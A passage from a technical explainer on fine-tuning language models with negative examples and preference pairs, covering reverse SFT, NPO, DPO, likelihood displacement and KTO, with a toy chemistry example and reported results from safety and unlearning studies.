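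The push is therefore strongest when the marked response is already improbable. Suppose the model gives salt water a probability of 0.450, table salt 0.350, carbon dioxide 0.199 and the piano text only 0.001, and a developer correctly marks the piano text as bad. Lowering its probability frees almost none for the other answers, but each update still raises their logits, and raises salt water's the most. After ten updates, the model gives salt water, which is also a wrong answer, a probability of 0.996.

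Ren and Sutherland analysed this effect for single updates and called it squeezing, because it pushes probability towards responses the model already favours. Training against rejected responses from another source, like the rude replies in OpenAI's fine-tuning guide, risks this effect.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, designed a loss whose push fades as the response becomes less probable. They took the DPO loss and dropped the preferred response, which gives

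loss = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β),

where p_ref is the response's probability under the reference model and β controls how quickly the push fades. The gradient is that of reverse SFT multiplied by 2p^β/(p^β + p_ref^β). This weight starts at 1, and with β = 1 it falls to 0.18 once the response is a tenth as probable as it was at first. As β approaches zero, the fading disappears and the method becomes reverse SFT.

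The table compares ten updates against the piano text under the three losses.

| Loss | Table salt | Carbon dioxide | Salt water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.350 | 0.199 | 0.450 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.350 | 0.199 | 0.450 |
| Negative preference optimization, β = 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Reverse SFT | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.996 |

Unlikelihood training leaves the other answers unchanged because the size of its update depends on the marked answer's current probability. Negative preference optimization compares that probability with its starting value, so even a response that began at 0.001 gets a full-strength first update. This does less damage than reverse SFT, but the near-miss answer still becomes more likely.

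### Collapse, and what prevents it

Zhang and colleagues tested the losses on unlearning, which means removing the effect of particular training data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all of TOFU, a data set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and then tried to make the model forget some of the authors. A loss succeeded if the model then behaved like one that had never trained on those authors, as judged by a statistical test, and kept its other abilities.

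Under reverse SFT, the model's general abilities soon dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the method's constant push away from the bad examples. For a simplified classifier, they prove that the parameters drift in proportion to the number of training steps under reverse SFT, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under their loss.

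When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of negative preference optimization passed the test. At 10%, the only method that passed and largely preserved the model's abilities combined negative preference optimization with ordinary SFT on the authors to be kept. Adding the positive examples also improved the forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the positive examples preserve the form of an answer while the negative ones remove particular facts.

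The trained model wrote fluent sentences containing false details about the forgotten authors. That is the right outcome for unlearning, since a model that had never encountered the authors would also guess, but in an assistant those answers would be violations. Models trained to reply "I don't know" instead tended to give that reply to commonsense questions too.

In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce harmful responses using only human labels of bad responses. Their method, distributional dispreference optimization, contrasts each bad response y⁻ with K responses that the model has written itself:

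loss = −log σ((β/K) Σᵢ log[p(yᵢ|x)/p_ref(yᵢ|x)] − α log[p(y⁻|x)/p_ref(y⁻|x)]).

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and α and β set the strength of the two parts. Averaging over several responses (11 in the experiments) limits the harm if one of them is bad. The model's own responses act as an anchor, because training raises their probability and lowers that of the labelled response.

Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant, on about 14,000 prompts from a safety data set. A reward model scored the harmfulness of the trained model's answers, and GPT-4 compared them with the original model's.

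| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Win rate over the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | |
| Reverse SFT on bad responses | 1.21 | 20.1% |
| SFT on preferred responses | −0.35 | 35.1% |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | 32.4% |
| DPO, with the model's own responses as the preferred ones | −2.97 | 52.4% |
| Full method | −4.27 | 61.8% |
| Full method without the model's own responses | −0.91 | 34.3% |
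| Full method without instructions for writing them | 1.09 | 21.8% |

DPO did better when the preferred response in each pair came from the model itself than when it came from the human preference data. Duan and colleagues attribute this to noise in that data, where many preferred responses were toxic.

The last two rows weaken the claim that negative labels alone produced the improvement. The researchers gave the model various instructions, some of them moral, for writing its own responses. Without these instructions, nearly all the improvement disappeared. The instructions described a good answer, so the responses used as anchors amounted to unlabelled demonstrations. The full method also lowered the helpfulness score from −11.86 to −13.17.

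### Negative examples within a larger loss

Findings about training on negative examples alone may not apply when the loss also includes positive ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, studied how each part of a loss acts over a whole training run. They took the final model's answers to held-out prompts and checked whether the gradient from each part of the loss at intermediate stages of training pointed towards those answers.

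Throughout training with negative preference optimization alone, the updates pointed towards the answers that the final model produced. The redistribution visible in a single update therefore seems to persist, and negative examples can steer a model towards a stable set of alternatives. The measurement does not show whether those alternatives are acceptable, because its target is whatever the final model produced.

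In DPO, by contrast, the preferred responses accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers on prompts similar to the training data. On prompts from another data set, the rejected responses pushed the model away from its final answers early in training and towards them later. Removing the rejected responses' contribution from the early phase lowered the model's win rate, so it was useful even while it opposed the direction of training. In PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods, the penalties for low-scoring samples consistently opposed the movement towards the final answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that these penalties keep the model exploring other responses. Most of their tests used models with at most a few billion parameters.

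### The likelihood-ratio experiment

Hamdan and Yuret separated the two kinds of example more cleanly by training two copies of one base model with SFT on the same questions. They trained one copy, the positive head, on correct answers and the other, the negative head, on wrong answers. They scored an answer by subtracting its log-likelihood under the negative head from its log-likelihood under the positive head.

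No step in this procedure lowers a response's probability. The negative head learns to imitate mistakes, and the score is higher for answers that are more typical of correct responses than of mistakes. This score is the same kind of ratio that Steinwart, Hush and Scovel used for one-class learning, with a set of real errors as the background.

The main test used the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, with 6,615 questions for training and 1,172 for testing. Mistral-7B, the base model, chose the correct option 60% of the time. SFT on all the correct answers raised this to 66%, and adding the negative head raised it to 81%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a description continues, the corresponding scores were 83%, 85% and 96%. A smaller Llama model showed similar gains.

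Most of the gain on the science questions came between 64 and 256 negative examples. Going from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points, while each doubling of the positive examples under SFT added less than one point on average. The positive examples were largely unnecessary. When Hamdan and Yuret replaced the positive head with the untrained base model, the learning curve had a similar shape and still ended well above SFT.

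They then varied the wrong answers. Near-misses from the other options for the same question helped the most, and wrong answers to different science questions helped less. Text from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano", helped the least, but accuracy still reached about 70%, higher than with SFT alone.

Likelihoods on the test questions help explain why. The positive head hardly lowered the likelihood of plausible wrong answers. The negative head made them much more likely and correct answers less likely, although its training included no correct answers. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the base model already knew the facts, since a few hundred wrong answers could not have taught them, and that the negative examples made this knowledge usable.

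Another possible explanation is that the negative head partly learned how test writers phrase wrong options, since those in the test come from the same source as those in the training data. This seems a particular concern for HellaSwag, where a language model wrote the wrong endings. The benefit from unrelated text suggests that learned phrasing does not fully explain the results on the science questions, but the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

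More importantly, the experiment measures only how a model chooses among answers, and the four-answer example shows how much that differs from writing them. Suppose one SFT update on table salt produces the positive head and another on salt water produces the negative head.

| Answer | Positive head | Negative head | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table salt | 0.605 | 0.238 | 2.54 |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.136 | 0.145 | 0.93 |
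| Salt water | 0.184 | 0.536 | 0.34 |
| "Is playing the piano" | 0.075 | 0.080 | 0.93 |

The ratio separates table salt from salt water very well, but it gives carbon dioxide and the piano text exactly the same score because neither head was trained on either. A multiple-choice test never includes the piano text as an option, so the tie doesn't affect the result. A model that generated text by seeking high ratios would have to deal with countless unrelated strings. Real heads generalise and would probably break many such ties correctly, but Hamdan and Yuret recommend the method for checking answers, not for writing them.

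*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against harmful fine-tuning that also needs only a few hundred negative examples to work well. The defence compares a safe model with a copy trained on unsafe examples, and uses the difference to suppress learning from harmful text. The attack success rate was 14.3% when the copy had trained on 2,500 unsafe samples, 14.5% with 1,000, 15.1% with 500 and 19.8% with 250. An and colleagues warn that the defence may fail against kinds of harm missing from the samples. Past a few hundred examples, covering more kinds of harm may therefore matter more than adding more samples.

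### Avoiding one answer and finding another

Negated questions test whether a model can avoid a particular answer and still respond sensibly. A model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" should name a city other than Madrid. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that leading models often repeat the original answer. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% of the cases where it had answered the ordinary question correctly, and GPT-5.6 Luna in about half.

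They then trained Gemma 3-12B on negated questions with several methods. In the table, "changed" is the share of cases in which the model dropped the original answer, and "right kind" is the share of changed answers in the same category as the original, such as cities. "Both" is the product of the two. Diversity is one minus the most common answer's share in each category. The figures are for new questions from the same source as the training data.

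| Training | Changed | Right kind | Both | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 100% | 58% | 91% |
| Unlikelihood | 100% | 54% | 54% | 75% |
| DPO | 100% | 43% | 43% | 74% |
| SFT | 97% | 100% | 97% | 8% |
| The researchers' method | 97% | 100% | 96% | 87% |

Unlikelihood training almost eliminated the forbidden answer, but nearly half of the replacements were of the wrong kind. By the combined measure, the model did slightly worse than before training. An answer of the wrong kind can still be literally true, as in "A banana is not the capital of Spain", but few users would find it acceptable. DPO had the same problem even though each of its pairs includes a preferred answer. DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses too, as the next section explains.

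SFT failed in the opposite way. Its answers were nearly always of the right kind, but a single answer made up about 92% of the responses in a typical category. This narrow bound also causes errors, because a model that answers "Paris" to every negated question about capitals will be wrong when the question is about France. When the answer to avoid was also the model's most common reply to negated questions, SFT reduced the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%.

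Yoon and colleagues propose a method that specifies no replacement answer. It measures how inserting "not" changes the model's logits, exaggerates that change until another answer is clearly more probable than the original, and trains the model to match the resulting probabilities. These still favour several cities, so the model learns which answer to avoid and keeps a range of sensible alternatives. On five other data sets, the trained model again changed its answer often (85%) and nearly always gave an answer of the right kind (98%).

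### The argument for prohibitions

Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that developers should focus on teaching models what people reject. Whether one response is better than another depends on the reader, the purpose and many qualities that trade off against each other. No finite set of comparisons can capture all this, so a model trained on comparisons may learn superficial cues, such as agreement with the user.

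Prohibitions are supposed to be simpler because a reviewer can check, for example, whether a response contradicts itself without deciding what the best response would be. Each prohibition also rules out some responses and never readmits any. Cheng claims that after enough prohibitions, the remaining responses are approximately acceptable. The argument draws on Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which one counterexample can refute a general claim that no number of confirming cases could prove.

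A response marked as a violation rules out every standard that would allow it, and a demonstration just as decisively rules out every standard that would forbid it. Popper's asymmetry therefore does not carry over to learning from labelled responses. In Gold's game, positive examples eliminate guesses that are too small, and negative examples eliminate guesses that are too large. Someone who sees only violations can never rule out the standard that forbids everything, which corresponds to total over-refusal.

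The claim that prohibitions are finite is more plausible for general rules than for examples. "Do not state falsehoods" is a single rule that covers salt water along with every other false answer. Applying it still requires knowing which answers are false, which the rule does not specify. If a developer teaches the rule through examples, the model has to infer how far to generalize from each one. The theoretical guarantees for negative labels avoid this problem only by assuming that every string outside the target eventually appears with its label.

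The set of permitted responses can also keep shrinking without becoming acceptable. A developer could rule out irrelevant sentences forever without ever ruling out the salt water response. In a trained model, however, prohibitions interact, because suppressing one response raises the probability of others. The ten updates against the piano text raised the probability of the salt water response from 0.450 to 0.996, even though nothing had made that response permissible again.

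Many prohibitions also depend on context, although Cheng describes them as stable and independent. For example, an assistant should refuse a request to "kill" a person but not a computer process. If developers draw the prohibitions broadly to account for this, they may permit too few responses. An assistant also needs some standard of helpfulness, because answering "I don't know" breaks hardly any rules against harmful or false content.

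Cheng offers no new experiments and relies on earlier successes of negative training, such as negative sample reinforcement. This method samples solutions to maths problems and penalises the wrong ones without reinforcing the right ones. According to Cheng, it matched reinforcement learning methods that use both signals. But this is weaker evidence than it appears when the samples come from the model itself. The probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to 1, so reducing the total for wrong answers is the same goal as increasing the total for right ones.

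The original four-answer example confirms this. Penalising the two wrong answers changes the logits of table salt, carbon dioxide, salt water and the piano text by +0.16, +0.08, −0.18 and −0.06, averaged over the model's samples. Rewarding the two right answers by the same amount gives identical changes. The methods can still differ when each update uses only a few samples, because rewarding right answers then favours whichever ones were sampled. Both methods need a grader to separate right answers from wrong ones, so the success of the penalties does not show that negative labels carry more information than positive ones.

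Cheng also cites negative preference optimization and distributional dispreference optimization, but both relied on more than negative examples. In Zhang and colleagues' harder tests of the first, the model also needed SFT on data worth keeping. The second, by Duan and colleagues, also needed responses written under instructions. The strongest support for learning from negative examples alone comes from tasks where errors are easy to recognise and the model already has good alternatives, such as avoiding repetition or choosing among four answers when the base model already knows the science.

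Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define through prohibitions, and proposes using negative constraints for safety, accuracy and consistency, and preferences for the rest. A result from Duan and colleagues fits this division. When they added high-quality positive examples to the training of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, its harmfulness score barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, but its helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78. The division is harder to maintain when a single answer has to satisfy both requirements, as with the negated questions. A prohibition such as "not Madrid" can be checked, but a model can obey it without naming another city.

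## Preference pairs and what they leave undetermined

A preference pair contains both a good answer and a bad one, but training on it doesn't necessarily make the model more likely to give the good answer. DPO, the standard way to train on pairs, optimizes only how likely the good answer is relative to the bad one, and this can increase while both answers become less likely.

### From choices to a loss

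DPO starts from the Bradley-Terry model of how people choose between two options. Every response y has a hidden score r(y), and a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) as before. If the scores are equal, the rater picks each response half the time. If one response scores higher by 1, the rater picks that response 73% of the time.

Earlier methods fit a separate reward model to raters' choices and then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's average score, with a penalty for leaving the reference model. For a given prompt, they maximise

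average of r(y) − β × average of log(p(y)/p_ref(y)),

where both averages are over the model's own responses and β sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model:

1. The best model under this objective is p(y) = p_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) + β log Z, which expresses the score in terms of the model's own probabilities.
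3. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels.

For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the result is

loss = −log σ(m), where m = β log(p(y⁺)/p_ref(y⁺)) − β log(p(y⁻)/p_ref(y⁻)).

The quantity m is the margin. The gradient of the loss is

−β × σ(−m) × (gradient of log p(y⁺) − gradient of log p(y⁻)).

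The factor σ(−m) is the probability that the model's implied scores assign to the wrong ordering. It starts at 0.5, when the model equals the reference, and shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause the model to degenerate.

### One pair on the compound question

In one pair, table salt (G) is preferred and salt water (N) is rejected. With β = 1 and updates of size 1, the first update raises table salt's logit by 0.5 and lowers salt water's by 0.5. The logits of carbon dioxide (H) and the piano text (U) do not change. Raising table salt alone would lower carbon dioxide's logit by 0.10, and lowering salt water alone would raise it by 0.10, so the two effects cancel.

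| Updates | G | H | N | U | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.578 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.088 | 0.247 |
| 10 | 0.832 | 0.092 | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.076 |
| 23 | 0.888 | 0.065 | 0.014 | 0.033 | 0.047 |
| Without end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Carbon dioxide loses probability only because the probabilities must sum to 1, and it always stays twice as likely as the piano text. SFT on table salt reached the same violation rate of 0.047 after ten updates, but carbon dioxide had fallen to 0.025 by then. Training on the pair is slower, but it leaves more probability on carbon dioxide, the correct answer that wasn't demonstrated.

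### A pair fixes only a ratio

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. The three models below have the same ratio between the probabilities of table salt and salt water, so they have the same loss.

| Model | G | H | N | U | DPO loss | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one update | 0.578 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.088 | 0.313 | 0.247 |
| Rest on carbon dioxide | 0.289 | 0.631 | 0.080 | 0.000 | 0.313 | 0.080 |
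| Rest on the piano text | 0.289 | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0.631 | 0.313 | 0.711 |

In the last two models, both responses in the pair are less likely than they were before training. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this freedom likelihood underdetermination. They add that the gradient fades once the gap is wide enough, and nothing in the loss then raises the preferred response's probability again. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses gradually declined during training, so other responses must have become more likely.

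Even where the DPO loss allows bad solutions, training may not reach them. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) constructs a case in which a model that minimises the DPO loss favours a response that appears in no pair and that the reference model never gives. Reinforcement learning with the same penalty would exclude that response. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that DPO training cannot reach this solution, because a response that starts at zero probability stays at zero. This is correct but rarely applies to language models, which give almost every string some positive probability.

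### Better is not the same as acceptable

Rafailov and colleagues note that adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the preferences. Preference pairs can therefore rank responses without determining how high a response must rank to be acceptable.

Suppose a rater sees "salt water" and "is playing the piano" and prefers "salt water". One DPO update on this pair raises the probability of "salt water" from 0.30 to 0.43, but it also raises the violation rate from 0.40 to 0.48, so the model gets worse even though the label is correct. The same thing happens whenever a rater has to choose the less bad of two unacceptable responses.

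One remedy is to let the rater reject both responses, an option that ordinary preference datasets lack. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds this outside option to the Bradley-Terry model and scores every response relative to it, so a response is acceptable in its context if its score is positive and unacceptable if its score is negative.

### What many pairs determine

With enough pairs for the same prompt, the ratios do fix a whole distribution. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that if the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws, the lowest DPO loss belongs to the model

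p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × (share of y among the preferred / share of y among the rejected)^(1/β).

If the rejected responses come from the reference model, this is again the SPIN formula, with β in place of λ. With β = 1, the optimum is the same as for SFT on the preferred responses, so the contrast adds nothing in the limit. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred responses matters most.

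A smaller β changes this. Suppose the rejected responses to the compound question come from the untrained model, and raters' preferred responses are 60% table salt, 30% carbon dioxide and, by mistake, 10% salt water. DPO with β = 0.1, a common setting, raises each ratio to the tenth power.

| | G | H | N | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected responses and reference model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
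| Preferred responses | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| DPO optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Preferred responses, if raters slightly favour table salt | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| DPO optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first case, the raters' mistakes disappear and the bound is tight, because salt water appears less often in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. SFT on the same preferred responses would have kept the mistakes, which is the best argument for pairs over demonstrations. In the second case, the raters' mild preference for one correct answer nearly eliminates the other, because the small β exaggerates whatever distinguishes the preferred responses, even if it has nothing to do with acceptability.

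These are the optima for a model that can set every probability freely and is trained on many pairs per prompt. In practice, data sets usually have one pair per prompt, and models use the same parameters for all responses.

### Likelihood displacement

In real models, a DPO update often lowers the probability of the preferred answer, though it would always raise it if each answer had its own logit. Several groups had noticed this before Razin, Malladi and colleagues named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and worked out where the probability goes. They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

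The first experiment reduced the problem to a single prompt, which gave a statement and asked the model to reply in one word whether it agreed. Each model had brief SFT, then DPO on one preference pair. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among those that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because other spellings such as "yes" replaced it.

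A toy calculation shows how the opposite answer can win. Suppose the model places the three replies on a scale of disagreement, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2, and training can shift only one internal number. Each reply's logit changes by its position on the scale times the shift. Favouring "No" over "Never" requires a negative shift, and the first update makes it −0.5.

| Reply | Position | Change in logit | Before | After |
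|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −1 | +0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| No (preferred) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Never (rejected) | 2 | −1.0 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Training on the pair has made "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended. But the two replies are so similar that lowering the probability of "Never" also lowers the probability of "No".

In a real model, long lists of numbers replace the single scale. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the preferred response tends to fall further the more its internal representation overlaps with that of the rejected one. From this they derive the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. For each response, one adds up the vectors that the model computes just before producing each token. With S⁺ and S⁻ for the two sums,

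CHES = S⁺·S⁻ − S⁺·S⁺.

The score is high if the sums point the same way. It is also high if the rejected response is much longer, because almost all such vectors point in partly the same direction.

To test the score, the researchers ranked the pairs in a public preference data set and trained models on 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. The higher the pairs scored, the more the preferred responses fell in probability, without exception. With the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred responses rose in probability. The number of characters or words separating two responses did not predict the effect, so a developer can't find the pairs that cause the drop by comparing their text.

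### When both responses are refusals

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the model itself and had a judge model mark each as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to choose when both responses had the same label. The models were already fairly safe, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of prompts.

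After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on new prompts dropped by similar amounts. Nothing in the data rewarded compliance over refusal. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

The researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. With these pairs, DPO raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that the refusal rates fell again. Pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have the lowest scores, so the filter mostly kept pairs with one response inside the acceptable set and one outside it. A pair of two refusals only ranks two acceptable responses and does not show the model what to avoid. Here, training on such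 pairs was enough to push probability out of the set.

### Repairs

The simplest fix is to add the SFT loss on the preferred response to the DPO loss, which penalizes any drop in that response's probability. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, this prevented the drop in refusals, though refusal rates ended up lower than with filtering. The added loss also pushes down answers that weren't demonstrated, as SFT does. On the compound question, one update with both losses at equal weight gives probabilities of 0.76 for table salt, 0.10 for carbon dioxide, 0.08 for salt water and 0.06 for the piano text, for a violation rate of 0.14. When plain DPO reaches that violation rate, carbon dioxide is still at about 0.13.

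Guo and colleagues trace the problem to how developers compute the loss. They prove that DPO's loss, in its ideal form, has the same gradient as a sum of two parts. One part raises or lowers the probability of each labelled response according to how often it wins. The other keeps the model near the reference model without using the labels. In practice, developers compute both parts only on the labelled pairs, which leaves the probabilities of all other responses unconstrained. If the second part covered all responses, then at the optimum the probability of every unlabelled response would change by the same factor, while winners would change by a larger factor and losers by a smaller one.

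Covering every possible response is impossible, so the PRO method treats all unlabelled responses as one. On the compound question, carbon dioxide and the piano text would count as a single answer with probability 0.30, and training would resist any change in that probability relative to those of the other answers. This prevents the collapse into gibberish but does not separate carbon dioxide from the piano text.

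#### Balancing the two responses

In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) change the weights of the two responses. They estimate how strongly the model connects each response to the prompt by measuring how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token. They give the more strongly connected response a smaller weight to stop the model from memorising it. With their settings, if the preferred response scores twice as high as the rejected one, it gets a weight of 0.52 and the rejected one gets 1.48. A further factor keeps the overall size of the update the same as in DPO.

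They trained three models of about 7 billion parameters on 20,000 pairs. The figures are the share of harmful requests in the StrongReject benchmark that got a safe response.

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 47.1% | 67.5% |
| DPO | 84.0% | 70.3% | 78.9% |
| Balanced DPO | 92.0% | 73.5% | 85.6% |

For Qwen, the new weights alone gave 85.3% and the further factor alone gave 86.6%, so most of the gain came only when both were used. Zhao and colleagues also used XSTest, but only its unsafe prompts, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

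The method may not work by reducing displacement. On unsafe prompts, safe responses usually had the stronger connection, so the weights reduce the pull towards the safe response and increase the push against the harmful one. That alone would free more probability for other responses. When Zhao and colleagues split their data in half, the half with the more uneven pairs produced larger margins but a less safe model, so a model can fit its preference data better and still behave worse.

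#### Floors and ceilings

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, replace the margin with absolute limits. The model is trained to stay as close as possible to a helpful reference model while keeping the probability of refusal above a floor for every unsafe prompt and below a ceiling for every safe one. For deciding when to call a software tool, the probability of the right behaviour has a floor and that of each of three wrong behaviours has a ceiling. The limits apply to each example separately, because a limit on the average would let easy examples make up for hard ones. Each example has its own penalty weight, which grows as long as the example breaks its limit.

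This mattered most for the worst cases. In the safety task, the average violation among the worst 5% of test examples was 0.09, compared with 0.31 when training limited the average violation. The model refused all held-out unsafe prompts, while its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. With other methods that refused as much, the win rate fell by 9%. On another set of unsafe prompts, 96% of the model's responses were harmless, compared with 45% and 47% for two settings of SafeDPO, a safety version of DPO. The models had at most 7 billion parameters.

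For the question about compounds, setting a minimum probability for "table salt" and a maximum for "salt water" would rule out models in which both probabilities collapse. "Carbon dioxide" would have no limit of its own, but keeping the model close to the reference would protect that answer and the piano text.

#### Labels without pairs

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) drops the pair altogether. As Guo and colleagues describe it, KTO needs only a verdict of good or bad on single responses, which takes less effort to collect than a comparison, and it uses a separate utility function for each verdict. With z for an estimate of how far the model has drifted from the reference overall, its loss is

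- 1 − σ(β(log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) − z)) for a good response
- 1 − σ(β(z − log(p(y)/p_ref(y)))) for a bad one.

A good response should therefore gain more than the model's general drift, and a bad one should gain less. Such labels can show that two responses are both acceptable or both unacceptable, which a preference pair cannot. Suppose a grader labels table salt and carbon dioxide good and the other two answers bad. With β = 1, the first update gives the four answers probabilities of 0.47, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.07. Both correct answers become more likely and keep their two-to-one ratio, as in the tight bound.

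Labels of "good" and "bad" seldom come in equal numbers. Guo and colleagues tested PRO on such labels with one good response for every hundred bad ones, and it performed about as well as with balanced labels.

### Where the rejected response comes from

The choice of pair determines which part of the boundary the model learns. The table shows one DPO update from the same starting point for different pairs. In the last row, a grader compares two of the model's own samples and keeps the pair if exactly one is acceptable. The update shown is the average over the pairs it keeps.

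| Pair | G | H | N | U | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| Table salt over salt water | 0.578 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.088 | 0.247 |
| Table salt over the piano text | 0.540 | 0.164 | 0.246 | 0.050 | 0.296 |
| Table salt over carbon dioxide | 0.559 | 0.103 | 0.254 | 0.085 | 0.339 |
| Graded samples | 0.513 | 0.217 | 0.189 | 0.081 | 0.270 |

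Only the graded samples raise the probability of the answer "carbon dioxide", because the model sometimes gives that answer and the grader passes it. They also penalize "salt water" most, simply because it is the most frequent error.

A rejected response is much less useful if the model would hardly ever give it. Consider again the model that gives salt water a probability of 0.450 and the piano text only 0.001. Ten updates on "table salt over salt water" reduce the probability of salt water to 0.05, while ten updates on "table salt over the piano text" reduce it only to 0.20. By then the model has learned that pair, so the weight σ(−m) has fallen from 0.50 to 0.05 and further training on the pair changes little.

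Rafailov and colleagues intended both responses in a pair to come from the reference model, but developers often reuse pairs that other models wrote. *CroCo* (2026) tested both options when tuning EuroLLM-9B across languages. DPO on EuroLLM's own responses improved the model in 10 of 14 settings. With responses from a different model, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, although DPO still did better than SFT on the same data.

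Sampling answers from the model does not determine which ones to pair. A common method draws several samples and pairs the best with the worst. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) points out that the result depends on which comparisons the data contain, not only on how good the winner is. With ten samples on the original compound question, the piano text is the worst about two times in three, and in those cases salt water never appears as a rejected answer.

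Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, drew 50 samples per prompt from the model being trained. One scoring model rated the samples' helpfulness and another their harmfulness. They took the safe sample with the best combined score as the preferred response and the most harmful sample as the rejected one. For comparison, they used ready-made pairs from a safety data set, with responses written by Alpaca-7B. They then fine-tuned every model further on ordinary instructions to see whether the safety training would last. The figures are the share of harmful responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

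| Model | Ready-made pairs | Own samples | Ready-made, after further tuning | Own samples, after further tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 66.3% | 58.1% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% | 3.5% | 48.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 75.4% | 71.3% |

Pairs from the model's own samples did better in five of the six comparisons, and Mistral's figures before further tuning are too low to separate. The samples' origin may not be the reason. Alpaca gained the most, but the ready-made pairs also came from Alpaca-7B, so they were already close to what that model would write. Choosing carefully among 50 candidates may have mattered more. Either way, further tuning removed most of the protection.

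### Evidence against the model's own errors

Tests on code suggest the opposite. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes by SFT on GPT-4o's solutions to programming problems. They then ran DPO with new GPT-4o solutions as the preferred responses and changed only the source of the rejected ones. Every preferred solution passed its tests and every rejected one failed at least one. The figures are the share of correct solutions among those sampled for new problems, so the violation rate is the remainder.

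| Training after the first SFT | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More SFT on the preferred solutions | 56.3% | 60.9% | 64.5% | 65.0% |
| DPO, errors from the model being trained | 52.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| DPO, errors from the same model before SFT | 54.6% | 59.6% | 63.9% | 65.9% |
| DPO, errors from the best smaller model | 58.5% | 62.6% | 65.5% | 67.5% |

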